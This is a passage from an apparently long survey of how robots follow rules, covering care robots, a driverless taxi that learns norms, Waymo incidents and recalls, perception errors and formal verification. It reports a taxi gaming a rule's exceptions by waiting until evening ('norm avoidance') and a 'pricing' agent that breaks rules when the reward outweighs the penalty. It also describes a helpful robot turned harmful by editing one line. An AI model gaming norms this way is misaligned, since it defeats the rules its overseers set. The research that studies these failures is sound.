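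One run of the bathroom simulation started with the robot's battery almost empty. The robot that added up scores left the resident as soon as it needed to charge. The governor's stored cases also favoured leaving early, but its settings overrode them, so the robot with the governor stayed nearby for as long as it could, charged, and then went to check on the resident.

With a full battery, the same robot went in after about fifteen minutes, which is the average visit of ten minutes plus one standard deviation of five. If visit lengths follow a bell curve, about 16% of harmless visits last longer than that. A resident who used the bathroom six times a day would face roughly one needless intrusion a day, and would probably get rid of the robot. Waiting twenty minutes would reduce this to about one a week, but would leave an injured resident on the floor for five more minutes.

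Much of this dilemma comes from the robot's limited options. It could stay outside, go in or charge its battery, but it could not knock. A robot that called through the door after fifteen minutes, and went in only if nobody answered, would avoid most of the intrusions without a better theory of ethics.

The robot had more choice in the later medication study. Its rules required it to alert a care worker if the resident acknowledged a reminder and then didn't take the dose. Ramanayake and Nallur created six cases by varying the importance of the medicine and the number of doses already missed, and tried four characters in each case.

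When the medicine was as important as insulin, every robot alerted the care worker after the resident's first broken promise. When it was something like a painkiller and she had missed no earlier doses, the robots differed. Two reminded her again and eventually only recorded the missed dose, which broke the rule. One that put well-being first alerted the care worker after a second broken promise. A robot with very little tolerance for risk kept reminding her until the simulation ended.

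Two ethicists rated the behaviour from 1 to 5. Their 48 ratings averaged 4.1, and the only one below 3 was for a robot that kept repeating its reminders. But the ethicists had instructions to take each robot's character into account, so the ratings partly measure whether a robot behaved in character. In one case, all four robots sent the same immediate alert, and one ethicist gave the robots that favoured autonomy a 3 and the one that favoured well-being a 5. The stored opinions also came from a single care practitioner, and another might have taught the robots to break different rules.

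The method has a more general weakness in situations nobody foresaw, because a search for the three nearest cases always finds three, however little they resemble the present one. A designer could set a maximum distance, beyond which the robot ignores the cases and asks a person. Even then, two situations can look similar because the stored descriptions omit what makes them different.

### Letting different interests dispute a norm

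One practitioner's opinions may not represent everyone a robot affects. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) proposes having software agents that represent different groups argue about whether a norm applies.

The main example is a driverless taxi with a rule against stopping on the road. The taxi company and law enforcement each have a representative, which Alcaraz calls an avatar. The company's avatar argues for an exception because taxis have to pick people up. The law enforcement avatar replies that the exception should not apply if there is a parking space nearby. An argument fails if an undefeated argument attacks it. If there is a free space nearby, the company's argument fails and the ban remains in force. Otherwise, the taxi may stop.

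Some disputes end in deadlock, for instance when two arguments attack each other. A ranking of the groups can break the tie. If it doesn't, the system treats the norm as not applying, so the norm doesn't restrict the taxi. This default is reasonable for a parking rule but poor for a rule that protects people from injury.

The avatars argue during training, in simulation. After each action, they determine whether the taxi has violated a norm, and the taxi learns to predict both its future violations and its future rewards. It then chooses the action with the fewest expected violations and uses reward only to break ties. Suppose a customer is waiting on the road near a parking space:

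| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |

The taxi drives to the parking space at 50 km/h. It would not stop on the road, however large the reward, while an action without violations was available.

In tests on a small grid, the taxi learned to deliver its passenger without violations and earned 77 of a possible 79 points. In a second version of the test, the taxi got around the speed limit by waiting until evening to finish the job. The avatars accepted lateness as an exception to the limit, and they counted a taxi as late if it was carrying a passenger in the evening. Alcaraz had removed the penalty for time spent without a passenger, so the taxi was not penalized for waiting.

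Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, and a later chapter of the thesis proposes ways to reduce it. Each "unless" clause that makes a rule more humane also gives a planner another condition it might bring about on purpose.

Alcaraz also tried a more flexible taxi that could accept one expected violation in return for a larger reward, and it took a short cut across the pavement. The taxi broke the rule only because doing so was quicker, whereas Ramanayake and Nallur's governor at least requires a past case in which an expert approved of something similar.

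The trained taxi cannot learn a new norm on the road. An operator can switch some existing norms on or off, but adding one requires retraining. SocialBot accepts new norms in conversation but, unlike the taxi, follows only one person's. A care robot would need to accept new norms while in use and follow those of more than one person.

### Road rules and real roads

Driving has an unusually complete set of written rules, and driverless cars already carry passengers. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) analyzes by hand all 307 rules in the UK Highway Code. For example, it splits one rule on poor visibility into a legal requirement that headlights "must" be on and a recommendation, without legal force, that fog lights "should" be on.

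The distinction between "must" and "should" rules settles some conflicts. If a "must" rule conflicts with a "should" rule, the car follows the "must" rule because the law requires it. If two "should" rules conflict, the car may follow either or neither. The word "should" therefore works like an "unless" clause with the exceptions left blank, which gives the car some freedom in situations that the code's writers didn't foresee. But the car still has to work out what counts as a good reason to use that freedom.

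Many "should" rules are also vague. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), which translates parts of the code into a restricted form of English that a computer can run, points out that people know how to "take extra care" but a machine may not. Other researchers want to remove the ambiguity. *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (2022) describes how to turn a written rule into a diagram of actions, add time limits, and build a driving program from it. Software can then check statements such as "at a stop sign, the car always stops first and proceeds only when there is a safe gap". *Towards a Digital Highway Code* (2022) also aims to find and resolve conflicts between rules. A precise code would help with stop signs, but a robot would still have no rule to follow in situations the code leaves out.

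Temporary changes to a road can be hard for driverless cars to handle. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways. It acted after the cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A widely shared video also showed a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. The department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety".

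Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere it offered them, which was in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems.

We cannot tell from the incidents why the cars behaved as they did. A car might enter a work zone because it failed to detect the closure, because it misunderstood what it detected, or because it had no good plan for what to do next. Only the last would be a failure of the default. Everyone who designs driverless cars expects roadworks, but their layout changes from one night to the next, so a general rule about closures still leaves the car a lot to work out on the spot.

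None of the four defaults is obviously right for a car approaching a closure at speed. Stopping in the lane is dangerous, a remote operator may answer too late, and the most similar past closure may have had its open lane on the other side. Slowing early and leaving the road would often be better, if there is a safe place to do so. The regulator chose the cruder solution of keeping the cars off freeways altogether. This makes trips longer for passengers, but it works even if nobody has identified the cause.

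### What evidence would show which default is safest

A useful comparison of defaults would need situations that the designers had not seen. One group could write the rules and collect the past cases, while another gathered test situations from accident reports and the experience of carers or drivers. Researchers would then run the same robot through every situation with each default.

Researchers should count harm from acting separately from harm from holding back, since a single score would hide the trade-off between them. They also have to include ordinary situations in tests about as often as they occur in real life. Ramanayake and Nallur's bathroom study had five cases, which is enough to show that a robot can intrude needlessly but not how often it would. For robots that ask for help, researchers should record how long people take to reply and how often their answers are right, including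 at night.

The results would probably favour different defaults for different machines. An armed robot should hold its fire and ask for advice. A care robot should call out, contact someone, and go in if it gets no answer by a set time. A car should slow down and get out of traffic before it waits for advice. Evidence could overturn any of these guesses, for instance if remote carers responded so slowly that people died while the robot waited.

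The researchers should also record whether the robot detected that its rules did not fit, because it will use a default only after detecting this. If most of the harm occurred when the robot failed to detect the problem, changing the default would prevent little of it. Designers would do better to improve the robot's ability to recognise unfamiliar situations, or to keep it out of places where they are common.

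## How errors in perception and translation defeat a sound rule

A robot can also go wrong when a correct rule fits the situation exactly. Suppose everyone agrees that the care robot should stay out of the bedroom tonight. It may still go in because its map puts the doorway half a metre too far away, so its software places it in the corridor when it has already crossed the threshold. This is a grounding error, in which the robot applies a sound rule to a false fact. Even with a perfect map, the robot may stop with its wheels just outside the door and reach into the room with its arm, because an engineer turned "do not enter" into a limit on the position of the wheels. This is a translation error, in which the legal conclusion is right but the limit on motion doesn't match it.

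*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) measured errors in both perception and translation in one experiment with a simulated robot arm.

### A forbidden cell and a checkpoint

The arm pushes a 9 cm cube across a three-by-three grid whose cells are 13.3 cm wide. The cube starts in one of the outer cells and has to reach the opposite one, so the direct route runs through the centre cell, which is off limits. A coloured sign changes the rules during the run. When it turns yellow, the cube must first visit a checkpoint cell. If the cube has stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turns green and the cube may enter the centre. Otherwise, the sign turns red and the arm has to stop moving.

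Waldner and colleagues wrote the rules in defeasible deontic logic, which adds obligations and permissions to defeasible rules. In simplified notation, two of them are:

cube ⇒ₒ not in centre ⊗ leave centre

green sign ⇒ₚ in centre

The double arrow marks a defeasible rule, the small "o" an obligation and the small "p" a permission. The permission ranks above the prohibition, so the cube may enter the centre when the sign is green. The symbol ⊗ means roughly "failing that", so the cube must stay out of the centre, and if it gets in anyway, it must leave. A plain prohibition would give the robot no guidance after a violation.

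The planner gets a camera image and the position of the arm, but not the position of the cube. A learned world model predicts the result of each possible push. A small program called a probe reads the cube's predicted position out of the model's internal representation, and the legal rules use that reading. The planner plans up to three pushes ahead, carries out one, and plans again.

Three agents share this equipment and treat the law differently:

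- The unconstrained agent ignores it and picks the plan that ends nearest the goal.
- The obedient agent discards any push that it predicts would put the cube in an illegal position.
- The pricing agent adds a penalty of 6.7 cm, half the width of a cell, for each predicted violation, so it breaks the law when doing so gains more distance than that.

### How often the arm kept the law

Each agent made 400 runs. The obedient agent kept the law in 64.7% of its runs, meaning that no part of the cube entered an illegal cell. It did so 5.9 times as often as the unconstrained agent, but it reached the goal in only 66.2% of runs, compared with 99.8% for the unconstrained agent.

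Much of this loss of success comes from errors in perception rather than from following the rule. If a cube strays into the centre before the checkpoint, the sign turns red and the arm freezes, even though its plan was meant to follow the rule. When the planner was changed to allow for errors, success and compliance both rose.

The pricing agent reached the goal in 95.8% of runs but kept the cube out of the forbidden centre in 44.8%. It treated breaking the law as one penalty to weigh among others, as did the simulated rescue vehicle that drove through hazard zones when it could earn enough points.

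The obedient agent also used the exception. While the centre was closed, it moved the cube in on 7.4% of the decisions where it could have, compared with 53.5% under a green sign. A robot that simply avoided the centre would have scored well on compliance without showing that it could follow a permission.

The researchers then gave the obedient agent the cube's true position from the simulator, and it followed the law in 93% of runs. The rules, logic and planner were unchanged, so perception errors account for the gap of about 28 percentage points. In the other 7% of runs, the planner or the simulated arm failed even with perfect information.

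### When the rule receives a false fact

On average, the cube ended up 3.1 cm from where the model and the probe had predicted, but a 9 cm cube in the middle of a 13.3 cm cell has only about 2 cm to spare on each side. One push in ten was off by at least 6.7 cm and one in a hundred by at least 19 cm, which is more than the width of a cell. If errors were independent, a run of ten pushes would have about a 10% chance of including one that large.

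Errors also triggered duties that should not have applied. The rule about leaving the centre took effect 129 times for the obedient agent, but in 68 of those cases the cube wasn't in the centre, so the arm interrupted its task to correct a violation that hadn't occurred. Compliance scores don't record these interruptions, because moving from one legal cell to another breaks no rule.

Driverless cars have made the same kind of mistake on public roads. Waymo's cars are supposed to follow two sensible rules, which are to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users will do. The software then wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and they drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's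 filing with the US road safety regulator, describes the fault and the recall of 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

The remedy changed the priority between the rules, so a car now stays stopped for the bus even if it judges that it is blocking somebody. The car may still misjudge this, but the error can no longer override its duty to remain stationary. Designers can use the same approach elsewhere by asking, for each exception, what would happen if the robot wrongly judged that the condition was met.

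Asking a person does not remove grounding errors either. In January 2026 another Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children. The car correctly treated the bus's status as uncertain and asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from US accident investigators, notes that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

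*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) traces a robot's failures in a laboratory to the stages where they occurred. The robot, a four-legged Spot, uses a vision-language model to infer rules from what it sees, such as keeping away from the area around a wet-floor sign. Other software marks the corresponding region on a map, and a controller keeps the robot out of it. Four of 30 runs on the physical robot failed. In one, the model was too cautious and blocked a safe route. The other three failed because of misplaced regions or misidentified objects. The controller enforced every region that the earlier stages had got right.

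The researchers attributed failures in 9.0% of runs on the real robot and 1.7% of runs in simulation to grounding. A higher rate on the real robot is expected, since real cameras give noisier depth measurements. But these percentages represent only about three failures and one failure, so they are better evidence of where failures occur than of how common they are.

Some grounding errors involve an object's identity, not its distance. In trials with a real robot arm, *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) found that the system could match a container's name to a different container that looked similar. A robot that fetches the wrong bottle of tablets may handle it carefully and still break the rule about whose medicine it is.

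### How much margin to leave

The simplest protection against position errors is a margin. Waldner and colleagues made the obedient agent treat the cube as larger than it was, and a margin of 4 cm raised compliance from 64.7% to 88.7%. This closed about 85% of the compliance gap between imperfect and perfect perception, without a better camera or a change to any rule.

The grid leaves little room for a larger margin. A cube against the outer edge of a side cell is 4.3 cm from the centre cell. If the margin applies on every side, a 5 cm margin would leave the cube no legal position in the four cells beside the centre. It would also be too small to cover the occasional error of 19 cm.

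Robots in crowds have the same problem. *CoCoNav* (2026) points out that when predictions of where people will walk are very uncertain, the margins around each person can grow until no route satisfies every margin. Its robot checks a normal plan and a backup plan, and brakes if neither passes.

A single fixed margin is also likely to be the wrong size much of the time. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) argues that the size of perception errors often depends on the system's state. A robot might locate a doorway to within 2 cm when it is nearby, but only to within 20 cm from across the room. A 2 cm margin would then be too small from across the room, and a 20 cm margin would be needlessly restrictive near the doorway.

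One alternative is to adjust the margin during the run. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) compare each prediction with what the cameras show a moment later. When recent predictions have been poor, their safety filter considers a wider range of possible states and judges the next action by the worst of them. They tested it on a physical arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, replaying throws that had failed and counting how many the filter rescued. When the images were two-thirds of a second old, the best competing method rescued 50% fewer throws than the filter did.

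The filter reacts only after it detects an error, so it offers less protection if the first error is the harmful one. In related simulations, it also left more tasks unfinished after some kinds of disturbance. Cao and Bansal consider an unfinished task better than a failure. That is fair when the failure would be a toppled vase, but it does not hold for every task a care robot might abandon.

Margins must cover errors in movement too. *Butter-Bench* (2025) describes a wheeled robot, controlled by a language model, that approached some stairs to photograph them as a warning to people but steered so badly that it drove off the edge.

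### What a threshold of certainty can do

Arkin's governor relied on accurate identification and would permit fire only if certainty about a target was above a set level. Such a threshold helps only if the certainty score falls when the system is wrong. One method that Cao and Bansal tested measures uncertainty by how much several predictors disagree. When the images were out of date, the predictors made similar errors, so the uncertainty score stayed below its alarm level. Similarly, if every image a drone learned from showed troop carriers on a particular road, the drone could classify a bus there as a troop carrier with 99% certainty, and raising the threshold from 95% to 98% would not prevent the strike.

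The right threshold also depends on how the rule uses the fact. Even a small chance that a hospital is present should be enough to stop an attack, but identifying vehicles as an enemy convoy should require high certainty because it permits the attack. Spot's map counts a patch of floor as safe if at least half of the measurements there fell on safe ground, which seems acceptable for avoiding grass but too lenient for avoiding a stairwell.

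A designer can also check each action against several possible situations instead of one. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies a shield of this kind to a system that guides aircraft along taxiways. The shield receives a set of possible situations that should include the true one with a chosen probability, and it allows an action only if it would be allowed in every situation in the set.

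This would suit precedents well, because the reason model treats each factor as either present or absent. Monday's decision allowed a biscuit because the child had done her homework. On Tuesday the robot is sure about the homework and bedtime, but can't tell whether a wrapper on the table means that she has had sweets. It must allow the biscuit if she hasn't, and may allow or refuse it if she has. Allowing the biscuit is permitted either way, so the robot can do that without finding out whether she has had sweets. If no answer were permitted in both cases, it should ask a parent.

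Three doubtful factors would produce eight versions of the situation, so Canavotto's test would take eight times as long, which is still very fast.

A false factor does more damage if the robot stores it. Suppose a mother allows a biscuit because the homework is done, and the robot wrongly records that the child had already eaten sweets. The case base now ranks homework above sweets, although the mother never considered sweets. One misread camera image would then affect every similar decision until somebody noticed. The robot could reduce this risk by reading the factors back to the mother before it stores the case.

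### Several limits from one rule

A rule against entering the centre cell sounds too simple to need interpretation. However, the cube might count as entering when its midpoint crosses the line or when any part of it does. The rule might also apply throughout each push or only where the cube comes to rest. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs under all four readings, looking only at this rule:

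| What must stay out of the centre | Unconstrained | Pricing | Obedient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any part of the cube, throughout the push | 11.3% | 44.8% | 65.5% |
| Any part of the cube, at rest | 13.0% | 49.7% | 83.3% |
| The cube's midpoint, throughout the push | 13.8% | 55.7% | 94.8% |
| The cube's midpoint, at rest | 35.2% | 68.0% | 97.8% |

The obedient agent's compliance ranges from 65.5% to 97.8% for identical arm movements. The three agents always rank in the same order, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any of the percentages. But anyone who required 90% compliance before allowing the arm into a factory would accept or reject it depending on a choice that the rule's author probably never made.

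The researchers did not rerun the experiment under each reading. An arm that only had to keep the cube's midpoint out of the centre would probably have cut the corners more closely. The table therefore shows how much the scores can differ, not how the arm would behave under each reading.

The purpose of a rule can often settle which reading is right. A ban on parking concerns where a car comes to rest, but if the centre cell held wet paint, touching it at any moment would do the damage. This supports Fuller's side of the argument about vehicles in the park, since even the word "in" must be read in light of the rule's purpose before a robot can obey it. Waldner and colleagues suggest that each rule should come with the exact measurement its drafters intended. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) does something like this for the instruction to avoid a wine bottle.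 Its definition of a violation covers touching the bottle, pushing something else into it, tilting it and spilling it, and the violation still counts after the robot has moved away.

Even numerical laws leave choices to the programmer. In an experiment that Robohub reported from a conference on robots and the law, researchers asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits using data from a car journey. Police officers rarely have to decide how many offences a speeding driver has committed. But a sensor can record a car's speed many times a minute, so the programmers had to decide whether each reading above the limit was a separate offence or an unbroken series counted as one, according to an extract quoted on Slashdot.

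The same gap has also affected physical robots. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes a robot that planned to turn on the spot and swung the back of its base into a cabinet. Turning on the spot doesn't move the robot's midpoint, so a check on the midpoint would have missed the collision. Afterwards, the robot's software checked the whole area the base would sweep through.

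*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026) describes a related problem with Waymo's cars. On faster roads, they might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. The software had the information it needed but set too weak a limit on how the car could proceed.

The words "protected site" would need the same treatment for a weapon. Suppose an army forbids firing at anything within 100 metres of a church. If the map stores a church 60 metres long as a point at its middle, the weapon could fire at a target about 70 metres from the wall. The programmer must also decide whether to measure from the target or from the edge of the expected blast, and whether the churchyard counts. A lawyer who approved the rule's wording would not have approved these choices unless somebody showed them to her.

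### A rule that arrives during the run

In another 400 runs, Waldner and colleagues added a rule after the arm had started. The sign turned white, and the new rule required the cube to go back to its starting cell. The cube was in the centre in 152 of these runs when the sign changed. In 112 of those, a green sign had permitted it to be there until then.

The duty to leave the centre resolved most of these cases, moving the cube to a legal cell by the next step in 114 of the 152. The cube eventually returned to its starting cell in 329 of all 400 runs. When an army or a hospital changes its rules during the day, some robots will already be in violation of the new rules, so it should include instructions for returning to compliance with each new prohibition.

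This is more flexible than Alcaraz's taxi, which needs retraining before it can follow a new norm. But the added rule used only the colour of the sign and the position of the cube, which the probes could already detect. A new rule about fragile objects would not have worked until somebody trained a probe to recognise them.

### How far the result generalises

The experiment was small and in some ways easier than real use. The researchers locked the cube to stop it rotating, and the sign always responded to the cube's true position, whereas a real checkpoint would need sensors. But the spaces were unusually tight, since few robots have to steer a 9 cm object through 13 cm gaps. A warehouse robot with a metre of clearance and the same 3 cm average error should do much better. Better world models would also reduce the errors. Speed is a separate obstacle, because the planner took 12.5 seconds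 for each push, although the legal reasoning took only 16.6 milliseconds per decision.

If compliance depends mainly on the size of the errors relative to the available space, engineers could predict it for a new robot from those two quantities. Researchers could test this by running the same rules on a physical arm, varying cell size, camera quality and the margin, while an independent tracking system records the cube's true position. If runs with the same ratio of error to space produced similar compliance across different arms and tasks, the result would generalise well.

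Waymo's freeway problems suggest that adding a margin around obstacles may not help when a robot mistakes what something is. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 incidents in April and May 2026 in which Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones. Six cars drove past ramp closure signs without recognising them, and seven drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said its software failed to recognise the zones "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, which does not separate errors in perception from errors in ranking the rules. An extra 4 cm around each cone would not have helped a car whose software didn't treat the row of cones as a barrier.

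The fix included better recognition, a higher priority for construction zones, and slowing down when a car detects it may be in one. Every affected car had the new software by the end of June. But three Waymo cars later entered another active closure, on Highway 101 near Burlingame, in one of the incidents that led to California's freeway ban (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The later incident may have had a different cause, but it shows how hard this kind of error is to eliminate.

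A trial on physical robots should therefore count misidentified objects separately from misplaced ones. For each violation, researchers would compare the true situation with the facts the robot used, the legal conclusion it drew, the limit it set and the movement it made. They should also give the same written rules to several engineering teams and run each team's version on the same robot, to show how much the translation changes behaviour as well as scores. If the versions behaved alike but often acted on false facts, money would be better spent on perception. If perception was equally accurate across versions but behaviour differed, the rule writers would need to specify the measurements too.

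## What tests and proofs show about constrained robots

Suppose a company wants to sell a care home a robot that stays out of bedrooms unless a resident may be hurt. The company could film the robot doing this once to show that the behaviour is possible. It could run the same situation several hundred times and report how often the robot behaved correctly. It could ask carers what the robot should do in a range of situations and count how often its choices matched theirs. Or it could prove that the software never commands the robot to enter without a sign of injury. This kind of proof, called formal verification, covers every state of a model of the software, including states nobody would think to test.

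No one kind of test or proof can replace the others. A robot whose software has passed a proof may still enter a room at the wrong time because it misidentified a sound. A robot whose decisions match those of carers in written cases may get stuck in the doorway. Much of the early evidence, including Arkin's cemetery and convoy scenarios, consists of demonstrations.

### A robot that simulates each action first

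Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, ran repeated trials on physical robots. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot with a "consequence engine", which simulates each action the robot could take and predicts how it would affect the robot and anyone nearby.

In their example, a person is walking towards a hole, and the robot has four possible actions. The engine scores the danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with 4 for a slow collision:

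| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves forward and to the right, into the person's path. This rule requires the robot to help, whereas Arkin's governor would always permit it to do nothing.

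The researchers used small wheeled robots, with one or two standing in for people. The hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in software. The stand-ins could not detect it, but they turned aside when another robot got in their way. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 actions, looking ten seconds ahead.

When one stand-in was at risk, the robot saved it in every run. The paper does not state how many runs there were, which matters because a robot that failed a quarter of the time would still succeed in ten runs in a row about 6% of the time.

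When two stand-ins were at risk, the robot saved both in 3 of 33 runs, one in 16 and neither in 14. Winfield (2014) explains in a blog post, also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, that it had time to save at least one. In the runs where it saved neither, it set off towards one stand-in and then turned towards the other, which Winfield calls dithering. The engine made a fresh decision every half second and kept no record of the last one, so nothing committed the robot to a rescue it had begun. The robot did better when small differences in timing led the engine to detect one stand-in's danger first.

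The researchers deliberately left out a rule for choosing which of the two to rescue because they thought ethicists should decide it. That is reasonable if the question is whose life matters more, but to stop dithering, the robot only needs to pick one at random and keep going while a rescue is still possible. The frequent updates did correct errors in the engine's predictions, so a better design would keep them but make the robot slower to change its target.

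A video of one of the three double rescues would not have shown this problem. Even 33 runs give only a rough success rate. The robot saved at least one stand-in in 58% of them, but the true rate could plausibly lie between about 41% and 73%. Waldner and colleagues' 400 runs per agent narrow the uncertainty to about five percentage points either way. Winfield's robot also had help that a care robot would lack. An external camera system tracked every robot, and the researchers had programmed in the location of the hole.

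### Turning a helpful robot against a person

A robot that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will harm them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) demonstrated this with two Nao robots in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*. One stood in for a person choosing between two buttons, only one of which brought a reward. The other was an assistant that had information about which button was right. It could do nothing, walk to either button or point to either one.

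The assistant predicted where both of them would end up and gave each a value, which was higher the further they were from the wrong button. Call these values q(person) and q(robot). The researchers changed only the line of code that combined them:

| Version | Value the robot maximises | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | q(person) | Pointed to the right button if the person was heading for the wrong one |
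| Competitive | q(robot) | Went to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | −q(person) | Pointed to the wrong button if the person was heading for the right one |

They ran each version three times for each of the person's starting choices. Three runs are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but enough to show that the change is possible.

In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield writes that a dishonest manufacturer could make such a change for profit, or a user or technician could choose bad settings. He worries most about hackers, who might alter the rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars. He suggests giving users no ethical settings to adjust, encrypting the rules, and having each robot check them against a secure server.

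Vanderelst and Winfield's paper proposes disabling a robot that fails the check, whereas the later article proposes disabling only its ethical rules. Both options have drawbacks in a care home, where a disabled robot cannot help a resident who has fallen and one without its ethical rules may walk into a resident's bedroom. Winfield doubts that any of these measures would stop a determined hacker. He once thought the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, but now seriously doubts whether safety-critical machines such as driverless cars should make ethical decisions at all.

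The danger is greatest when a robot chooses all its actions by a measure of human welfare, because reversing the measure's sign would make the robot seek to harm people. A constraint that only vetoes actions carries less of this risk. If someone deletes the rule against entering bedrooms, the robot may intrude, but it does not acquire the goal of doing harm. Removing such a constraint from an armed robot would still be dangerous.

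Locking every rule would prevent parents from adding precedents. A better arrangement would let them add precedents but not change a short list of fixed prohibitions or the software that applies the precedents. Changing the prohibitions could require two people, as changing the laws of war does in Arkin's design. Test results should name the exact version of the software and rules tested, because changing one line can make the results worthless.

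### Proving that the software chooses as intended

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues use model checking, in which a program runs the robot's decision software and tries every possibility wherever events could go more than one way. The program reports any possibility that breaks the required property as a counterexample. If it finds none, the property holds throughout the model.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied this to a rewritten version of the consequence engine. A real arena has endless possible positions, so they used a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. Two people each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step.

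Researchers proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that nobody fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. They did prove that if the robot believed someone was in danger and believed it had a safe path to that person, it never came to believe that the person had fallen in.

In this model, the robot always saved one particular person and saved the other about 28% of the time. The physical robot saved at least one person 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. The robot in the grid model could cross the arena in one step, and its first move always took it to the same corner. Exact results about a model can therefore differ greatly from how a physical robot performs.

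The researchers then removed the grid and tested the engine alone. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four bad outcomes: the person or the robot falling into the hole, and the person or the robot being in a collision. This makes 65,536 possible cases. They proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will put the person in the hole only if it predicts that every other action would too. This result holds for any arena layout but depends on the engine's predictions.

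Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, proved a similar property for software that selects among whole plans. The software chooses, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan". *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes their example, an uncrewed aircraft making an emergency landing. Its designers ranked harm to people as the worst result, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The aircraft might be able to land in an empty field, on an empty road, in a field with power lines or in a field with people. The researchers checked every combination of these options and confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft would land on the road only if the empty field was unavailable.

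The proof assumes the aircraft has identified the fields correctly. If the camera misses people lying in long grass, the aircraft may land on them without violating the theorem. The proof also takes the ranking as given. The road and the field with power lines both count as risks to property, so they rank equally, even though a landing among the power lines might also hit other aircraft on the ground.

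### From the proof back to the robot

A later project tried to bring the proof closer to the software on a physical robot. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues gave a Nao robot a separate ethical layer that used Asimov's three laws, in order of priority, as a test code of ethics. If the robot's ordinary options would leave a person in danger, the layer generated points where the robot could intercept the person. The researchers also wrote a program that automatically converted the robot's decision code into a form the model checker could use.

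With two options to compare, the checker explored 1,192 states and confirmed each law in under a minute. With three, the researchers gave up on the check after a week. They had let the checker consider circular comparisons, in which A is safer than B, B is safer than C, and C is safer than A, so no option is best and the robot chooses nothing. The researchers then ruled these out, which is reasonable when the comparisons are between distances. The checker covered about 1.7 million states and took roughly three days for each law.

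In the rescue trials, the robot compared five options, more than the proof covered. Because the robot compares options in pairs, the result probably extends to five, but anyone relying on that extension would want it proved.

The team ran five demonstrations and reported a single trial of each. In one, a stand-in for a person walked towards a dangerous object while ordering the robot to go there too. The robot blocked the stand-in's path before obeying the order. It had misjudged the walking times and approached from the side instead of waiting on the path. Adding a rule that favoured arriving early produced a cleaner interception. The proof could not have revealed the timing error because it took the predicted times as inputs.

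Bremner and colleagues claim to prove only that the robot will act "for the right reasons", not that it will act correctly in an unpredictable world.

Uncertain outcomes are a further difficulty. The consequence engine predicts one result for each action, but a real robot may have to choose between a certain bruise and a 5% chance of a fatal fall. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) notes that machine ethics has rarely dealt with such uncertainty. Forbidding every action that might break a rule would leave a robot almost nothing it could do, while forbidding only actions above some probability of breaking one requires someone to set the threshold. For each possible outcome, their software checks whether the choice would be defensible in hindsight, given the odds when it was made. They tested it on an imagined automated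 library, a very different setting from that of a robot with seconds to act.

### When the rule itself is wrong

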